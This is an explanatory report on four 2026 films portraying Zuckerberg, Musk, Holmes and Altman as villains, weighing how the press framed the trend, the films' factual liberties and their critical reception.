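# Technology executives as villains in Hollywood's autumn 2026 films, and the place of "Artificial" among them

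## What happened in autumn 2026, and who called it a trend?

In the autumn of 2026, four films about well-known American technology executives reached festivals and cinemas within weeks of one another. *The Social Reckoning* is about Mark Zuckerberg, *Musk* about Elon Musk, *You Can See Everything* about Elizabeth Holmes and *Artificial* about Sam Altman. Journalists soon described them as a single event in which Hollywood had turned on the people who run the technology industry. By 6 December, three of the four had opened in American cinemas. Critics had reviewed *Artificial* at festivals, but it was not due to open to the general public until Christmas Day.

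Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its board dismissed him in November 2023 and took him back within five days. Zuckerberg started Facebook as a student at Harvard and still runs the company, renamed Meta in 2021. Musk heads the rocket company SpaceX, owns the social network X and helped to found OpenAI. Holmes founded Theranos, a blood-testing company that collapsed after journalists showed that its technology did not work as she had promised. She went to prison in Texas in 2023 for defrauding investors.

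| Film | Director | Subject | Form | US distributor | First showing (2026) | US release (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Social Reckoning* | Aaron Sorkin | Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | Drama | Sony Pictures | 29 September, London | 9 October |
| *Musk* | Alex Gibney | Elon Musk (SpaceX, X) | Documentary | Bleecker Street | 8 September, Venice Film Festival | Limited from the weekend of 9 October; nationwide 16 October |
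| *You Can See Everything* | Nathan Fielder and Lance Oppenheim | Elizabeth Holmes (Theranos) | Documentary | A24 | 6 September, Telluride Film Festival | 16 October |
| *Artificial* | Luca Guadagnino | Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Drama | Neon | By 6 October; played at the New York Film Festival | 25 December |

A distributor buys the right to release a film and pays to market it, and is often a different company from the one that made the film. Amazon, for instance, paid to produce *Artificial*, but Neon is releasing it. A limited release is an opening in a few cinemas, common for documentaries and for films whose makers hope to win awards.

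Half of the films are documentaries, in which the executives appear as themselves. Only *Artificial* is mainly about an AI company. *The Social Reckoning* dramatises the events behind the Facebook Files, the Wall Street Journal's 2021 reports on internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a Facebook employee. Theranos sold blood tests. *Musk* runs to nearly four hours and covers its subject's companies, politics and family, with AI as one of several topics. Elon Musk is also a character in *Artificial*, played by Ike Barinholtz.

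### How the press named it

Journalists were writing about technology founders as screen villains well before these films. Fortune (2023) described "tech bros" as an established archetype descended from the mad scientist, and Kelly (2026), in *‘Are we the baddies?’*, published in February by the European start-up news site Sifted, already treated the awful technology worker as a worn-out trope. The new development in September was a cluster of films about real and famous people, with release dates close enough together for one article to cover them all.

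Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Are This Fall's Favorite Movie Villains* appeared on 8 September, the day *Musk* premiered in Venice, and seems to be the first piece to group all four films. It is a cheerful viewing guide to the season's "truly unsympathetic baddies", listing each film's director, subject and date. It is thin evidence about the films, because its judgement on *Musk* relies on other people's reporting and its judgement on *Artificial* on a trailer.

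A day later The Contrarian, an opinion site opposed to Donald Trump, put the same four films into a much larger group. Its culture columnist, Meredith Blake, began with *The Uprising*, Paul Greengrass's drama about the English Peasants' Revolt of 1381, in which thousands of people marched on London against new taxes. She added *Ink*, Danny Boyle's film about Rupert Murdoch's purchase of the Sun newspaper in 1969, and *Coyote vs. Acme*, a family comedy in which the cartoon coyote sues the maker of his defective gadgets. Blake saw in all of them anger at the ruling class in general, medieval or modern, and treated technology executives as the newest kind of rich person to attract it.

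*Hollywood turns on big tech* (Sottile, 2026), published by CNN on 5 October, covers the four films and *The Altruists*, a forthcoming Netflix series about Sam Bankman-Fried, the jailed founder of a cryptocurrency exchange. Katie Drummond, editor-in-chief of the technology magazine WIRED, told CNN that the films give an outlet to people who resent the very rich pushing technology on them. The article also quotes Altman on the trailer for *Artificial*. He thought it "looks like an awful movie" but added that he supported people's creativity.

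The next day, M.G. Siegler published *Tech CEOs* (Siegler, 2026) in his technology newsletter, Spyglass. He named Altman, Musk, Holmes and Zuckerberg as the season's replacements for Freddy Krueger and Michael Myers, and wondered whether the timing meant anything. Hollywood has released pairs of very similar films before, with two about volcanoes in 1997 and two about objects hurtling towards Earth in 1998. But the volcano films shared a plot, and Siegler expected the four new films to have little in common beyond their subjects' industry. He saw a different target in each: AI, social networks, the cult of the all-powerful founder, and the start-up habit of faking success until it arrives. This description is more careful than his headline, and it fits poorly with the idea of a single, Hollywood-wide trend.

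Politico had published its own article by 8 October, when the Russian state outlet Vesti relayed its argument in a short item (Karymova, 2026). According to Vesti, Politico wrote that American film-makers had for years preferred to find their villains abroad, in Russia, China and the Middle East, but were now targeting the heads of technology companies. Vesti also reported that Politico described the four subjects as selfish, irresponsible, cowardly or cruel to varying degrees, and attributed the timing to dread of AI, court cases over the harms of social media, and technology founders' closeness to the Trump administration.

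Vesti's item adds no observations of the films to Politico's, so the two count as one source. A Russian state outlet also has an obvious interest in a remark about Hollywood's Russian villains, and may have given it more prominence than Politico did. The remark is also too simple, since Fortune could already describe the technology villain as a settled type in 2023, which means Hollywood was looking for villains at home before 2026.

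All of these articles came out before 9 October, when the first of the four films went on general release in the United States. The writers were working from trailers, festival reports and early reviews, and some said so; Siegler called what he was passing on "early buzz". The trend was therefore a forecast when they first described it. That forecast could still be right, but the writers agreed partly because they had seen the same publicity and the same release calendar.

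The claims grew broader once the films began to open. *Silicon Valley's horror shows* (Pandey, 2026), which the news site Axios ran on 11 October, presents the four films as a sharp turn away from those that had celebrated founders and investors. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of Silicon Valley at the University of Washington, told Axios that the country had been through "an ardent love affair" with technology and had fallen out of love fast. On 12 October, Monica Castillo used the same metaphor in the A.V. Club's *Hollywood's finally ready to show the true face of tech villains*, where she wrote of "breakup movies". She thought that the technology founder on screen had moved closer to a James Bond villain.

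Steven Zeitchik (2026) went furthest in *How ‘You Can See Everything’ Exacts Hollywood’s Revenge on Big Tech*, written for The Hollywood Reporter the week the Holmes film opened. He reads the films as a reply from writers and directors to an industry that expects AI to take over their work. The trade paper's readers have a stake in that quarrel, and he was openly on their side. His article is good evidence of how some people in Hollywood wished to see the films, but weaker evidence of why anyone made them.

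*How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian* (Chow, 2026), which TIME published on 12 November, shifted the discussion to the films' consequences. According to its summary, they could damage the technology industry's ambitions for AI or "backfire spectacularly" on Hollywood.

### Three films, four or seven

These writers agreed that there was a trend but disagreed about what belonged to it. The A.V. Club counted three films, leaving out *You Can See Everything*. Gizmodo, Siegler, Politico (as Vesti relayed it) and Axios counted four. CNN counted four films and a television series. The Contrarian listed seven films, including one set in the fourteenth century.

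Holmes disappeared from the headlines as the story spread abroad. In Pakistan, The News International's *Hollywood takes aim at Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman over AI fears* (2026) covered only the films about those three men. In the Brazilian magazine Veja, the headline of Almeida's *Zuckerberg, Musk e Altman* (2026) names the same three as Hollywood's new villains, as does the summary of *Hollywood’un yeni kötüleri* (2026), from Euronews' Turkish service. Holmes is the easiest to leave out because she has lost her company and her fortune and is in prison, while the men run some of the most powerful companies in the world. Zeitchik conceded that she was less relevant than the others but kept her in because he thinks she and her husband embody a Silicon Valley attitude that outlived Theranos.

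The size of the trend depends on which theme a writer thinks the films share. If it is resentment of the rich, *The Uprising* and *Ink* belong and the AI industry is incidental. If it is misconduct by technology founders, Holmes and Bankman-Fried are central cases, since both went to prison for fraud. If it is unease about the people who now hold power over technology, Holmes is mainly of historical interest. If it is fear of AI, as in The News International's headline, only *Artificial* and part of *Musk* qualify.

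The four-film version has the most support, and the grouping is sensible because the four feature films portray four real people from one industry and were released in one season. However, someone picked these titles because they matched. The list can therefore establish that a cluster exists, but not how large a share of the year's films it makes up or whether studios had come to a common view of technology executives.

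### What "villain" means

Writers used the word "villain" loosely in this coverage. Gizmodo used it for someone unsympathetic. Pandey wrote of "creepy villains" whose ambitions may do more harm than good, a description that covers their effects as well as their manner. Castillo's Bond villain is either a joke of his former self or a robotic judge and executioner, and a man who is merely a joke need not have hurt anybody. By the loosest of these definitions, any unflattering portrait makes its subject a villain, so the claim that Hollywood has made villains of technology executives becomes almost impossible to test.

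The rest of this report uses "villain" in a stricter, more useful sense, to mean a person whose choices cause the harm in the story and whom viewers are meant to condemn. This excludes characters who do damage that the film presents as excusable or the result of circumstances, and characters who are vain, cold or absurd but not responsible for what goes wrong.

In Sorkin's earlier film about Zuckerberg, *The Social Network* (2010), Zuckerberg is an antihero rather than a villain. Played by Jesse Eisenberg, he meets the first condition because he betrays his best friend. But as Sottile points out, he also has a boyish energy that makes him fun to watch and sometimes wins him sympathy. The film shows the harm he does and still keeps viewers partly on his side. Siegler wondered whether Holmes might also come across as an antihero in *You Can See Everything*. Her fraud conviction doesn't settle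 that question, because the directors chose how to portray her.

The same test applies to dramas and documentaries. A documentary-maker works from what the subject did, but chooses which events to include, whom to interview and how to arrange the material. Those choices can steer an audience towards or away from blame as surely as a script can.

The powerful man at the centre of such a film is not necessarily a villain either. The Contrarian listed *Ink* as an example of anger at billionaires, but then reported an early BBC reaction that the film presents Murdoch as a fearless rebel against snobs. Blake warned readers not to assume that any film on her list was hostile to its subject. She also asked whether viewers might leave the cinema admiring the men they had watched. That is a separate question, because the definition concerns the response a film is meant to produce, and viewers may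 respond differently.

The word "villain" is also not a judgment of the real person, because a film can make its subject a villain whether it is entirely accurate or invents half its scenes.

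## How do the films about Zuckerberg, Musk and Holmes portray them?

Aaron Sorkin's *The Social Reckoning* makes a graver and more direct accusation than the documentaries *Musk* and *You Can See Everything*, which depend more on what people say to the camera. In Sorkin's film, Mark Zuckerberg lets Facebook draw people into extremism because the features responsible also keep them on the site, and a mob attacks the United States Capitol as a result.

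### Zuckerberg and the Facebook Files

Frances Haugen worked at Facebook from 2019 to 2021, after jobs at Google, Pinterest and Yelp. She gave the Wall Street Journal thousands of pages of internal records, according to the Associated Press (2025). In September 2021, the newspaper began publishing the Facebook Files, which alleged that the company put profit before safety and hid its own research from investors and the public. Jeff Horwitz, the reporter Haugen worked with, had specialised in political investigations in Washington.

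The best-known article reported that Facebook's own researchers had found that Instagram, which the company owns, made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Other articles described drug cartels and human traffickers using Facebook openly, and the company's weak response to posts that could incite violence in developing countries.

The article closest to Sorkin's theme was about the news feed, the ranked list of posts each user sees. In 2018 Facebook changed the ranking to favour posts that drew comments and shares. The Journal reported that employees warned that the change rewarded outrage, and that Zuckerberg resisted some of their proposed fixes because people might use the site less. This is the strongest support in the Facebook Files for treating Zuckerberg as a villain, because it ties a harm to his own decision, not just to the company.

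Facebook disputed the articles but did not call the documents fake. On 17 September 2021 Horwitz told the American radio network NPR that the company was "not denying any of this stuff" (quoted in Marthoz, 2026, *The Social Reckoning. Assessing its lessons for journalism*). The next day Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, accused the Journal of quoting selectively and misrepresenting the company's motives. In October Zuckerberg said it was illogical to accuse Facebook of promoting anger for profit, since advertisers do not want their ads beside angry posts. Advertisers may dislike such posts, but Facebook also earns more when people spend more time on the site, and the Journal's report was about that incentive.

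Sorkin told Vanity Fair (2026) that *The Social Network* was about how Facebook was invented and the sequel is about "what it's become". The sequel opens with a drunken woman shouting racist abuse at police officers. Levitt (2026) explains in *This Bonkers Jan. 6 Scene Ruins Aaron Sorkin's Smug Sequel* that she is an old friend of Haugen's who used to be on the left, and that Facebook has since drawn her into far-right groups. Haugen, played by Mikey Madison, comes across a video of the woman complaining about the police and starts to search Facebook's systems for an explanation.

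According to *The Social Reckoning Doesn't Reckon With Much Of Anything* (Bui, 2026), she finds signs that the company's algorithm has radicalised many users. Nobody at work will listen, so she takes her concerns to Horwitz, played by Jeremy Allen White. A second storyline, set in early 2021, follows Zuckerberg as he rehearses for a congressional hearing with a crisis publicist.

Jeremy Strong's Zuckerberg has a smaller part than the publicity implied. *'The Social Reckoning' is Frances Haugen's story, not Mark Zuckerberg's* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports that at least half an hour passes before he appears, and describes him as a side character, an isolated billionaire in a bunker of an office. Haugen, who answered questions after an early screening, was glad that the film included him. She told Hinchliffe that the public needed to understand how few checks there are on someone so powerful. As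 the film's heroine, Haugen is not a neutral judge of it.

Critics disagreed about Strong's performance. Bui saw a cross between a Bond villain and a robot trying to be human, with glimpses of an angry, emotional man whenever an adviser played by Bill Burr provokes him. Castillo, in The A.V. Club, found the character too intent on success to risk it for any other cause, and almost comically uninterested in other people. Little White Lies' *The Social Reckoning review* called the performance "curiously timid" and described it as pitying Zuckerberg more than attacking him.

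The script lets him defend himself. In a trailer described by the radio station Hot 92.9, someone accuses him of pouring bad information into society, and he replies, "I'm a free speech absolutist and I'm not the one who's lying." But according to Levitt, viewers learn that he has probably been censoring negative comments on his own Facebook posts.

### The Capitol riot

The case against Zuckerberg culminates on 6 January 2021, when Donald Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming Joe Biden's election. Sorkin cuts between the crowd and a situation room at Facebook, where executives are watching the news and Trump's posts, and several urge Zuckerberg to take the posts down. Levitt writes that he ignores them, and Castillo writes that he insists his company is not in the business of censorship. Haugen's old friend is among the rioters and hesitates briefly before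 her rage returns. Levitt takes the sequence to mean that Zuckerberg is responsible for the riot and that the friend would never have joined it without Facebook.

Sorkin believes something similar. He blames Facebook for the riot, according to a preview of the film carried by the radio station WZID. Marthoz reports that Sorkin also told the French weekly Le Nouvel Obs that Trump would never have won the presidency without the company's algorithms.

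The film's main evidence is Haugen's statement that Facebook's algorithm was responsible for 64 per cent of the people who joined extremist groups on the site, and that these people had not looked for the groups themselves. The figure is genuine but predates the Facebook Files. It comes from a 2016 internal presentation, which the Journal made public in May 2020 in an article Horwitz co-wrote. It shows that most people who joined such groups did so through Facebook's recommendations, but not how many would have joined anyway or how many went on to do anything violent.

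Other evidence is mixed. An internal Facebook review, published by BuzzFeed News in April 2021, found that the company had been slow to recognise the groups claiming a stolen election as a coordinated movement. This supports Sorkin's view that Facebook's failures contributed to the riot. But in an experiment during the 2020 election, published in Science in 2023, academics working with Meta showed some users posts in order of time instead of the usual ranking. After three months, those users' political attitudes had not measurably changed. Three months is a short time, and the average user is not the person most likely to join an extremist group, so the experiment counts more heavily against Sorkin's claim about Trump's election than against the film's claim about radicalised individuals.

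Facebook also did more that day than Levitt's description of the scene suggests. It took down a video in which Trump told the rioters he loved them, and locked his account that evening. The next day Zuckerberg announced that the suspension would last indefinitely. The company blamed the people who attacked the building and those who had encouraged them. Its critics could fairly reply that it acted only after the violence had begun.

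Trump stays in the background of the film. Sorkin has said that no one speaks Trump's name and that he kept Trump signs out, according to The Washington Times (2026). Bui found this evasive, as if the film were avoiding the political change it described. Leaving the riot without a named instigator also places more of the responsibility on Zuckerberg, who hosted the posts.

Many critics disliked the scene. Starner (2026), in *The Social Reckoning's Most Controversial Scene Might Be The Worst Of 2026*, thought it was probably the worst thing in any film that year. Levitt thought that most of the film worked and that using the riot made sense in principle, but found Sorkin's handling of it smug. Bui found the scene disconnected from the main story, as though Sorkin had added it to create suspense.

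### What Sorkin changed

Sorkin had to change the timing of real events to bring his two storylines together at the riot. Little White Lies points out that Zuckerberg's hearing took place in March 2021 and the Facebook Files appeared that September. Bui writes that in the film, Haugen's reluctance to hand over the most damaging documents and Horwitz's ignorance of technology delay the articles until the eve of the riot. Pandey also notes that Sorkin changed the chronology and other details, and refers readers to a comparison published by Reuters.

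Moving the hearing forward by two months makes little difference to the story's meaning, since Zuckerberg did have to answer to Congress about misinformation after the riot. The change to the articles matters more, because on screen two people have evidence of the danger and fail to publish it in time. In reality, the Facebook Files came out eight months after the riot, and there was no race to publish them before it. The change makes it look as if a quicker newspaper might have prevented the riot, and turns an argument about Facebook's long-term effects into a thriller.

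Little White Lies called the altered dates "inexcusable" in a film about facts and misinformation. In Sorkin's defence, dramas routinely compress events, and the official synopsis of *The Social Reckoning* describes the film only as "inspired by the true story". The documents also describe the same problems regardless of when they were published. But viewers can't tell which dates are real, and the invented ones strengthen the film's most serious charge.

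Sorkin took liberties with his heroes too. His Horwitz cannot use GPS to find a meeting in San Francisco, leaves much of his work to two interns and makes sexist remarks to one of them. The real Horwitz admitted in 2021 that he had no Facebook account, but he has since written a book about the company, and he shared a Pulitzer Prize with Engen Tham for a Reuters investigation into Meta. Madison is 27 and Haugen is 42, a gap that Little White Lies considered pointless, although Haugen was in her mid-thirties during the events. *The Social Reckoning Stars Explain Why They Decided Not To Meet* (Scott, 2026) reported that Madison and White chose not to meet the people they were playing.

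The film's most consequential omission is Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer until 2022. Sorkin instead surrounds Zuckerberg with composite advisers, including Burr's character. Haugen told Hinchliffe that Sandberg was the executive who had to deal with Myanmar and Sri Lanka, and that without her the film has no natural way to show harm outside the United States.

Sandberg's absence shifts more of the blame to Zuckerberg and deprives the film of some of its best evidence. United Nations investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had helped spread hatred in Myanmar, where the army killed thousands of Rohingya Muslims. Sorkin instead built his climax on the American riot, for which the company's responsibility is much harder to establish.

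### How critics received it, and whether Zuckerberg is a villain

Reviews of the film as a whole ranged from warm to scathing. Zacharek (2026), in *Aaron Sorkin's The Social Reckoning Is a Brisk, Old-School Journalism Thriller*, liked the pace and the acting but found Sorkin's approach "somewhat professorial". Bahr's (2026) mixed review for the Associated Press, *Movie Review*, called the film "classic Sorkin", for better and sometimes for worse, and wondered what David Fincher, the director of *The Social Network*, might have made of the script. Turner (2026), in *Off the Mark*, wanted to see more of the reporting itself, including the searches for sources and long hours over documents. Little White Lies gave the film two out of five.

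Writers who specialise in technology were more forgiving, because they cared about the message. In *Social Reckoning is media literacy with a $30m budget*, written for people who work in online safety, Whitelaw (2026) argued that the critics' dislike hardly mattered because the film was not meant to please them. The headline of Hardawar (2026), *The Social Reckoning is a timely reminder that we shouldn't trust Meta*, reads almost like a public warning. Both men already followed Meta closely, so their approval suggests that the film makes a case that informed critics of the company recognise, but not that it would persuade anyone new.

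Several reviewers thought that the story lacked an ending. Larsen (2026), in *The Social Reckoning*, wrote that the film is not quite sure how to handle the fact that nobody seems to have heeded the whistleblower. Marthoz compared the Facebook Files with Watergate, which brought down a president, and noted that technology companies have so far escaped strict regulation. However, Hinchliffe reports that in August 2026 Meta reached an $18 billion settlement over harm to children's mental health. That settlement does not address the political extremism at the centre of Sorkin's film.

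Zuckerberg meets both parts of the definition of a villain. In Castillo's account, the algorithm harms people because it works as he ordered it to, and he refuses to act when his own executives beg him to. Sorkin cuts from Zuckerberg's inaction to the violence, leaving little doubt about whom viewers should condemn.

The label fits less well in other respects. Zuckerberg is offscreen for much of the film, and Haugen investigates a system that thousands of people built and ran. If Little White Lies is right that Strong's performance invites pity, it also conflicts with the script. The film argues most forcefully for personal blame in the riot scene, where Sorkin departs furthest from the record.

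### Musk as his family and critics describe him

Alex Gibney's *Musk* tries to explain how Elon Musk acquired such wealth and influence, rather than building towards a single disaster. It runs for 225 minutes, with a ten-minute intermission. Gibney has made documentaries about the fraudulent energy company Enron, the Church of Scientology and, in *The Inventor*, Elizabeth Holmes, so he has experience with subjects who have the means and motive to take legal action.

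According to Gizmodo, the film approaches Musk through his political power. Gibney covers the 2024 presidential election, in which Musk spent more than $250 million supporting Trump and other Republicans. He then turns to the Department of Government Efficiency, which Musk led in the first months of Trump's second term and which cut federal staff and spending. The film also examines Musk's companies, which have kept growing in value through controversies that would have stopped most businesses, and his relationships with the mothers of his children.

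Much of the testimony comes from people who were once close to Musk. According to The Contrarian, Gibney's witnesses include Justine Musk, who was Musk's first wife, Ashley St. Clair, who had his thirteenth child, and his father, Errol. St. Clair said that in 2025 she declined to sign a $40 million non-disclosure agreement. If her account is right, it shows how Musk's money can keep damaging stories out of public view, which is relevant to a film about his influence.

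Witnesses like these know things that financial filings don't contain, such as how Musk treats people. But they may have grievances, and an unhappy family history is poor evidence about the effects of a government department or the safety of a car. The charges about politics and business need support from documents and from people who worked with him or lost their jobs because of him. A viewer could believe everything St. Clair says and still think Musk's companies have done more good than harm.

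Musk's defenders also have answers to the public charges. SpaceX made landing and reusing rockets routine, and Tesla helped create a mass market for electric cars. Supporters of the Department of Government Efficiency saw it as a long-overdue attack on waste. They can also point out that American voters elected Trump and that Trump gave Musk his authority. This doesn't excuse any of Musk's decisions, but it does mean that the political harm attributed to him depended on other people's choices, whereas Sorkin's Zuckerberg can simply order the posts taken down.

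Musk made no such arguments in his response. Within about a day of the premiere he had called the film "worse than dogshit", according to The Contrarian, which took the insult as a sign that Gibney had struck a nerve. The insult is weak evidence for that, since Musk insults many things in public and an unfair film could annoy him as much as an accurate one. His team also made legal threats.

The audience in Venice gave the film a long standing ovation, Pandey reported critical acclaim there, and Siegler described the reviews as "solid" in early October. Festival audiences often applaud at length, so the reviews are better evidence of the film's quality, but good reviews do not show whether Gibney's explanation of Musk is correct.

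Gizmodo and The Contrarian both outline *Musk* without mentioning AI, while Siegler expected before the release that Gibney would touch on it, and on OpenAI in particular. The film therefore contributes more to the season's argument about the power of technology executives than to any argument about AI.

Castillo counted *Musk* among the films in which businessmen avoid responsibility for what their products do to people. By that description he is a villain, and Gizmodo's report that the film portrays him unfavorably supports this reading. The description best fits the parts about his companies and the cuts to government, where he had direct authority, but it fits poorly with those about his childhood and marriages, which may explain his conduct without showing that it harmed the public. The film runs nearly four hours, long enough to include both, and a viewer may leave strongly disliking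 Musk without a clear idea of the main thing he is supposed to have done wrong.

### Holmes in her own words

Elizabeth Holmes is the only one of the three whom a court has already judged. In January 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors in Theranos, which had claimed it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. The jury acquitted her of defrauding patients. A judge sentenced her to more than eleven years in prison. Holmes pleaded not guilty and told the jury she had believed in the technology.

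*You Can See Everything* begins a few weeks before Elizabeth Holmes reported to prison. Nathan Fielder and Lance Oppenheim worked on the film in secret over three years, and it runs nearly three hours. Fielder reportedly moved in with Holmes, her husband, Billy Evans, and their two young children. He could therefore watch her at home after the verdict, when she had good reason to want a better reputation. *The Inventor*, which investigated the Theranos fraud, and the television series *The Dropout*, which dramatised it, lacked this access.

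Fielder is best known for *The Rehearsal*, a television series in which he helps people practise difficult moments, often with actors and elaborate replicas of real places. He usually lets an awkward silence continue until the other person fills it, sometimes revealing more than they meant to. He and Holmes are both skilled at controlling how a conversation looks to other people. Gizmodo compared their meeting to that of an unstoppable force and an immovable object, because she had made her fortune through charm and manipulation.

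In the trailer, Fielder and Holmes discuss her reputation for dishonesty, and she assures him, "I'm always being real," as her newborn coos in the background. A viewer who knows about the fraud may hear another lie, while someone else may feel sorry for a mother about to leave her baby. Both reactions are possible because the film-makers let her speak for herself, in a setting that encourages sympathy, about a subject on which she has little credibility.

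Commentators divided along similar lines. Siegler, who had not seen the film, wondered whether it might start a comeback for Holmes, who is due to move to a halfway house in 2027. Zeitchik treated it as Hollywood's revenge on the technology industry. The distributor, A24, avoids the choice in its publicity, which promises a "journey into the abyss" and an "intimate portrait of an enigmatic felon", a phrase that acknowledges her guilt but suggests there is still something to find out about her.

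The disagreement is about what a long, close portrait does for a person convicted of deception. If Holmes is good at winning people over, three hours on screen give her another audience, and viewers may come to like her before they have thought about the investors. But her efforts to persuade Fielder could show how the fraud worked better than an expert's explanation would. Viewers would have to notice what she is doing largely on their own, because Fielder is reluctant to explain himself.

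The film may also include a more recent allegation, reported by The Contrarian, that Holmes was planning a new and improved version of Theranos as she prepared for prison. In 2025 Evans was raising money for Haemanthus, a start-up developing diagnostic tests. The company said publicly that it was not a second Theranos and that Holmes was not involved. A plan she discussed before prison would not disprove that statement, but it would make her look less sorry about Theranos and more as if she was waiting to try again.

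Holmes therefore doesn't easily fit the definition of a villain, even though the case against the real woman is the most firmly established of the three. Her choices caused serious harm, but most of it happened years before filming began. The film is about a convicted woman, her family and a director trying to work out whether she is telling him the truth. In that story, the people she could still harm are those who might believe her, including Fielder and the audience.

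## Does "Artificial" make Sam Altman a villain?

Like Elizabeth Holmes, the Sam Altman of Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial* can make intelligent people believe in him. Guadagnino and his screenwriter, Simon Rich, leave much less doubt than Nathan Fielder does about what viewers should think of this gift. Their Altman wins over the scientist he needs, barely listens to warnings about safety and puts OpenAI's growth ahead of its founding ideals. He meets both parts of the definition of a villain, although the worst harm at stake, a catastrophe caused by AI, has not happened.

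### Twenty years with Ilya Sutskever

Guadagnino is best known for the romance *Call Me by Your Name* and the tennis drama *Challengers*. Rich is a humorist who wrote for the American sketch show *Saturday Night Live* for several years. Andrew Garfield, who plays Altman, also appeared in *The Social Network* as the friend whom Zuckerberg betrays.

The main character is not Altman but Ilya Sutskever (Yura Borisov), a co-founder of OpenAI who joined three other board members in dismissing Altman in November 2023. *'Artificial' Is a Horror Film of Our Horrific Times* (Yorke, 2026) describes an opening set in 2003, when Sutskever, aged 17, bursts in on Geoffrey Hinton (Mark Rylance), a computer scientist and future Nobel laureate, to ask for a job. Hinton sends him away, but Sutskever returns moments later and points out on the board what Hinton has missed.

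In 2012 Hinton and Sutskever auction their work and end up at Google, where an executive cannot see how to make money from it. Sutskever wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Hinton thinks it is decades away and wants to know first that it is safe. Altman and Elon Musk (Ike Barinholtz) don't share his doubts, and by the end of 2015 Sutskever has left Hinton to start OpenAI with them.

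The other main characters work at OpenAI. Monica Barbaro plays Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who is sceptical of Altman. Cooper Hoffman plays Greg Brockman, the chairman of the board. The story continues through the board crisis.

Rich follows Sutskever from the age of 17, so viewers learn what Sutskever hopes for before Altman starts to use it. Sutskever is frustrated when Altman enters the story as the answer to his problem, and the audience can see why he would want to trust Altman.

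Critics did not agree on what to call the film's tone. Listings describe *Artificial* as a comedy drama, and The Verge called it a satire. Yorke thought it a "straight-faced horror film". Adams (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Spills the Guts of Tech-Creep Sam Altman's OpenAI*, saw a farce in the style of a teenage comedy, with kegs of beer and grown men who giggle when Murati walks in. The headline of Magidson (2026), in *NYFF Film Review*, describes it as both funny and terrifying. These descriptions are compatible if the comedy comes from how childishly the characters behave and the horror from what they control. Ryan (2026), in *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed*, made that connection by comparing the film to Martin Scorsese's *The Wolf of Wall Street*, a comedy about a crooked stockbroker. He wrote that in Guadagnino's version, a similar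 "dirtbag party boy" is in charge of the future of humanity.

### New York and London

*Artificial* had its world premiere at the New York Film Festival on Monday 5 October, as Esquire Singapore's *The Artificial Teaser Is Like The Social Network Meets Ex Machina* (2026) had announced in September. Dennis Lim, the festival's head of programming, introduced the screening, according to mxdwn Movies' *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Praised For Its Nuanced, Unflattering Portrayal Of Sam Altman* (2026). By 11 October the film had reached the London Film Festival, where The Upcoming reviewed it in *London Film Festival 2026* (2026).

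Most of the first reviews were favourable. Dellinger (2026), in *The Reviews Are In*, a round-up for Gizmodo, reported a Rotten Tomatoes score of 92 per cent the day after the premiere, meaning that 11 of 12 critics had recommended the film. The score doesn't measure how favourable the reviews were, and one more bad review would have lowered it to 85 per cent.

Zacharek (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, called the film both exhilarating and despairing, a warmer verdict than she gave *The Social Reckoning*. In London, Wales (2026), in *Artificial LFF review*, said it had restored her faith in Guadagnino after *After the Hunt*, his poorly received 2025 drama. Siegler reported talk of Oscar nominations for Garfield and especially Borisov.

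Some of the praise came with reservations. In the review *Artificial*, the blogger bobwp (2026) gave the film four stars out of five but thought Guadagnino "didn't quite nail it". Duffy (2026), in *Film Review*, considered it an Oscar contender that leaves a sour taste. Monica Castillo gave it a B in The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins*.

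Olga Artemyeva was much harsher in ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026). She found very few real human exchanges in a film that blames the dangers of AI on human failings. She also complained that Rich makes clever people stupid so that nobody can miss the message, and singled out Barinholtz's Musk as sketch comedy. The Financial Times also compared the performance to *Saturday Night Live*, but Variety enjoyed it and thought it stopped just short of caricature.

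Artemyeva expected nearly everyone else to praise *Artificial* because nearly everyone already fears its target. That explanation has some merit. Ryan, who admired the film, told his readers he was fairly sure that OpenAI was the reason he no longer had a full-time job. Writers' work is among the easiest for chatbots to imitate, so a critic may find it hard to separate the film's quality from the pleasure of seeing Altman attacked. But the same critics also had good reason to like an attack on Facebook, and many of them disliked Sorkin's.

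### How Altman gets his way

The most quoted description of Garfield's Altman comes from The Verge, which called the character a "manipulative, power-hungry psychopath who lies as easily as he breathes" in a passage quoted by Pandey. Other critics compared him to fictional villains. IndieWire, as quoted by Dellinger, called him a cross between Regina George, the schoolgirl tyrant of *Mean Girls*, and Agent Smith, the computer program that hunts people in *The Matrix*.

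When Altman recruits Sutskever, who is lonely and feels undervalued at Google, he embraces him, and Guadagnino moves the camera in on Altman's hand. The A.V. Club describes the gesture as a welcome for a misfit. It also begins a relationship that Altman will use, and the close-up draws attention to his grip as well as his affection.

Later, around campfires and at parties, Altman leads the whole company in chanting "Feel the AGI!" Adams sees the chant as part of a slow effort to turn OpenAI into a cult that worships only Altman. Sutskever, absorbed in his laptop, is the last to see what is happening. In these scenes, Altman is responsible for more than his own opinions, because he is creating a workplace where it would be embarrassing to express doubt.

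In another scene, from the final trailer, Altman's team pleads with him to take safety more seriously, and the camera reveals that he is playing the puzzle game Candy Crush on his phone. He also declares in the trailer that he is not a scientist. Strange (2026), in *Sam Altman Can’t Stop Lying in the Explosive Final Trailer for ‘Artificial’*, thinks these moments are meant to undercut the idea that Altman is an engineer rather than a gifted salesman. The phone game is more damaging. Plenty of good executives are not scientists, but here Altman's team is warning him about a danger, and he has the authority to act but is not paying attention.

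Yorke's account complicates the charge of lying. She wrote that Altman alone among the film's many "talented grifters" is consistent, because he never pretends to be benevolent. The teaser trailer supports her, since according to LaineyGossip, Altman predicts in a voiceover that AI will be the downfall of society and is pleased to have the chance to profit from it.

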